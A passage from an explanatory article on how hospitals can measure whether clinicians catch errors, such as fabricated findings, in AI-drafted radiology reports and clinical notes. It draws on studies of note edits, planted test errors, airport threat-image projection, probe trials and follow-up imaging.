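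Text edits are even harder to interpret. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 AI-drafted clinic notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which probably reflects specialty and writing habits as well as errors. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced text in such notes, they added hedging more often than they removed it. If a radiologist changes a fabricated "there is a pneumothorax" to "possible pneumothorax", the text has been edited but the false finding is still in the report.

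Finding out what an edit did requires comparing it with the source. *Actionable Feedback* used a language model to classify each change, giving it the draft, the final version and the patient's earlier notes. A radiology version would also need a reliable reading of the image, and would still have to check unedited sentences for errors.

### Planted test cases

A hospital that plants errors in draft reports knows where they are, so it can directly measure the share that reviewers catch. Airports already do this with software that adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the security officer afterwards that the threat was not real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport detected 88% of these threats.

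That figure may overstate performance. When 51 officers rated a sample of the images, they judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An officer who learns to recognise the fakes can score well without being good at finding real weapons. Errors written by hand and planted in draft reports could have the same weakness. Real errors from earlier drafts would be more realistic, but a collection of errors that reviewers had caught would leave out the ones that are hardest to notice.

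Planting errors may also make reviewers more vigilant. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. When the researchers added 50 test trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms.

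In a later experiment with two possible targets, the students improved mainly on the one that appeared more often in the test trials. A hospital that planted only false pneumothoraces might therefore make its radiologists better at catching those but not invented comparisons. Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit to targets seeming more common. If the same is true of radiologists, a hospital will measure a higher catch rate during a test than it gets after the test ends.

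Small tests are also imprecise. With 50 planted errors, the margin of error around an 80% catch rate is about 11 percentage points. Reading the old scans used for the test would add to everyone's workload.

### Discovery after signing

Some of the people best placed to notice an unsourced statement see the report only after the radiologist has signed it. Dr. Hale knows whether anyone phoned at 4:10 p.m., and the patient knows that he had no scan in March. Their checks take none of the radiologist's time, but they work only if these people read the report closely and tell someone about the error. By then, other staff may already have acted on the report.

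A later scan can expose false findings and omissions, but few patients have one soon enough. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, the AI analysed the first scans of 35,896 patients, of whom only 1,375 (3.8%) had follow-up imaging within 30 days. Those 1,375 patients were probably not typical, since doctors usually order another scan when something worries them.

Disease also changes between scans. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but some clots may have dissolved. A fabricated pneumothorax could similarly escape detection, because a normal film the next day would look like a recovery.

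Pathology, the examination of tissue from a biopsy or operation, provides firmer evidence about tumours. It can show that a reported mass doesn't exist if someone samples the site. A false report of "unchanged" makes a biopsy less likely, so the error may go unnoticed until the tumour has grown or spread.

Hindsight can also distort these comparisons, as in the study of earlier mammograms that Brady cites. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* describes one way to reduce this problem. Reviewers first re-read the old scans without knowing which patients had developed cancer. One of them then learned the tumour's location and graded the original reports. Hospitals could review suspected errors in AI drafts in the same order, starting with the image and the records available on the day the radiologist signed.
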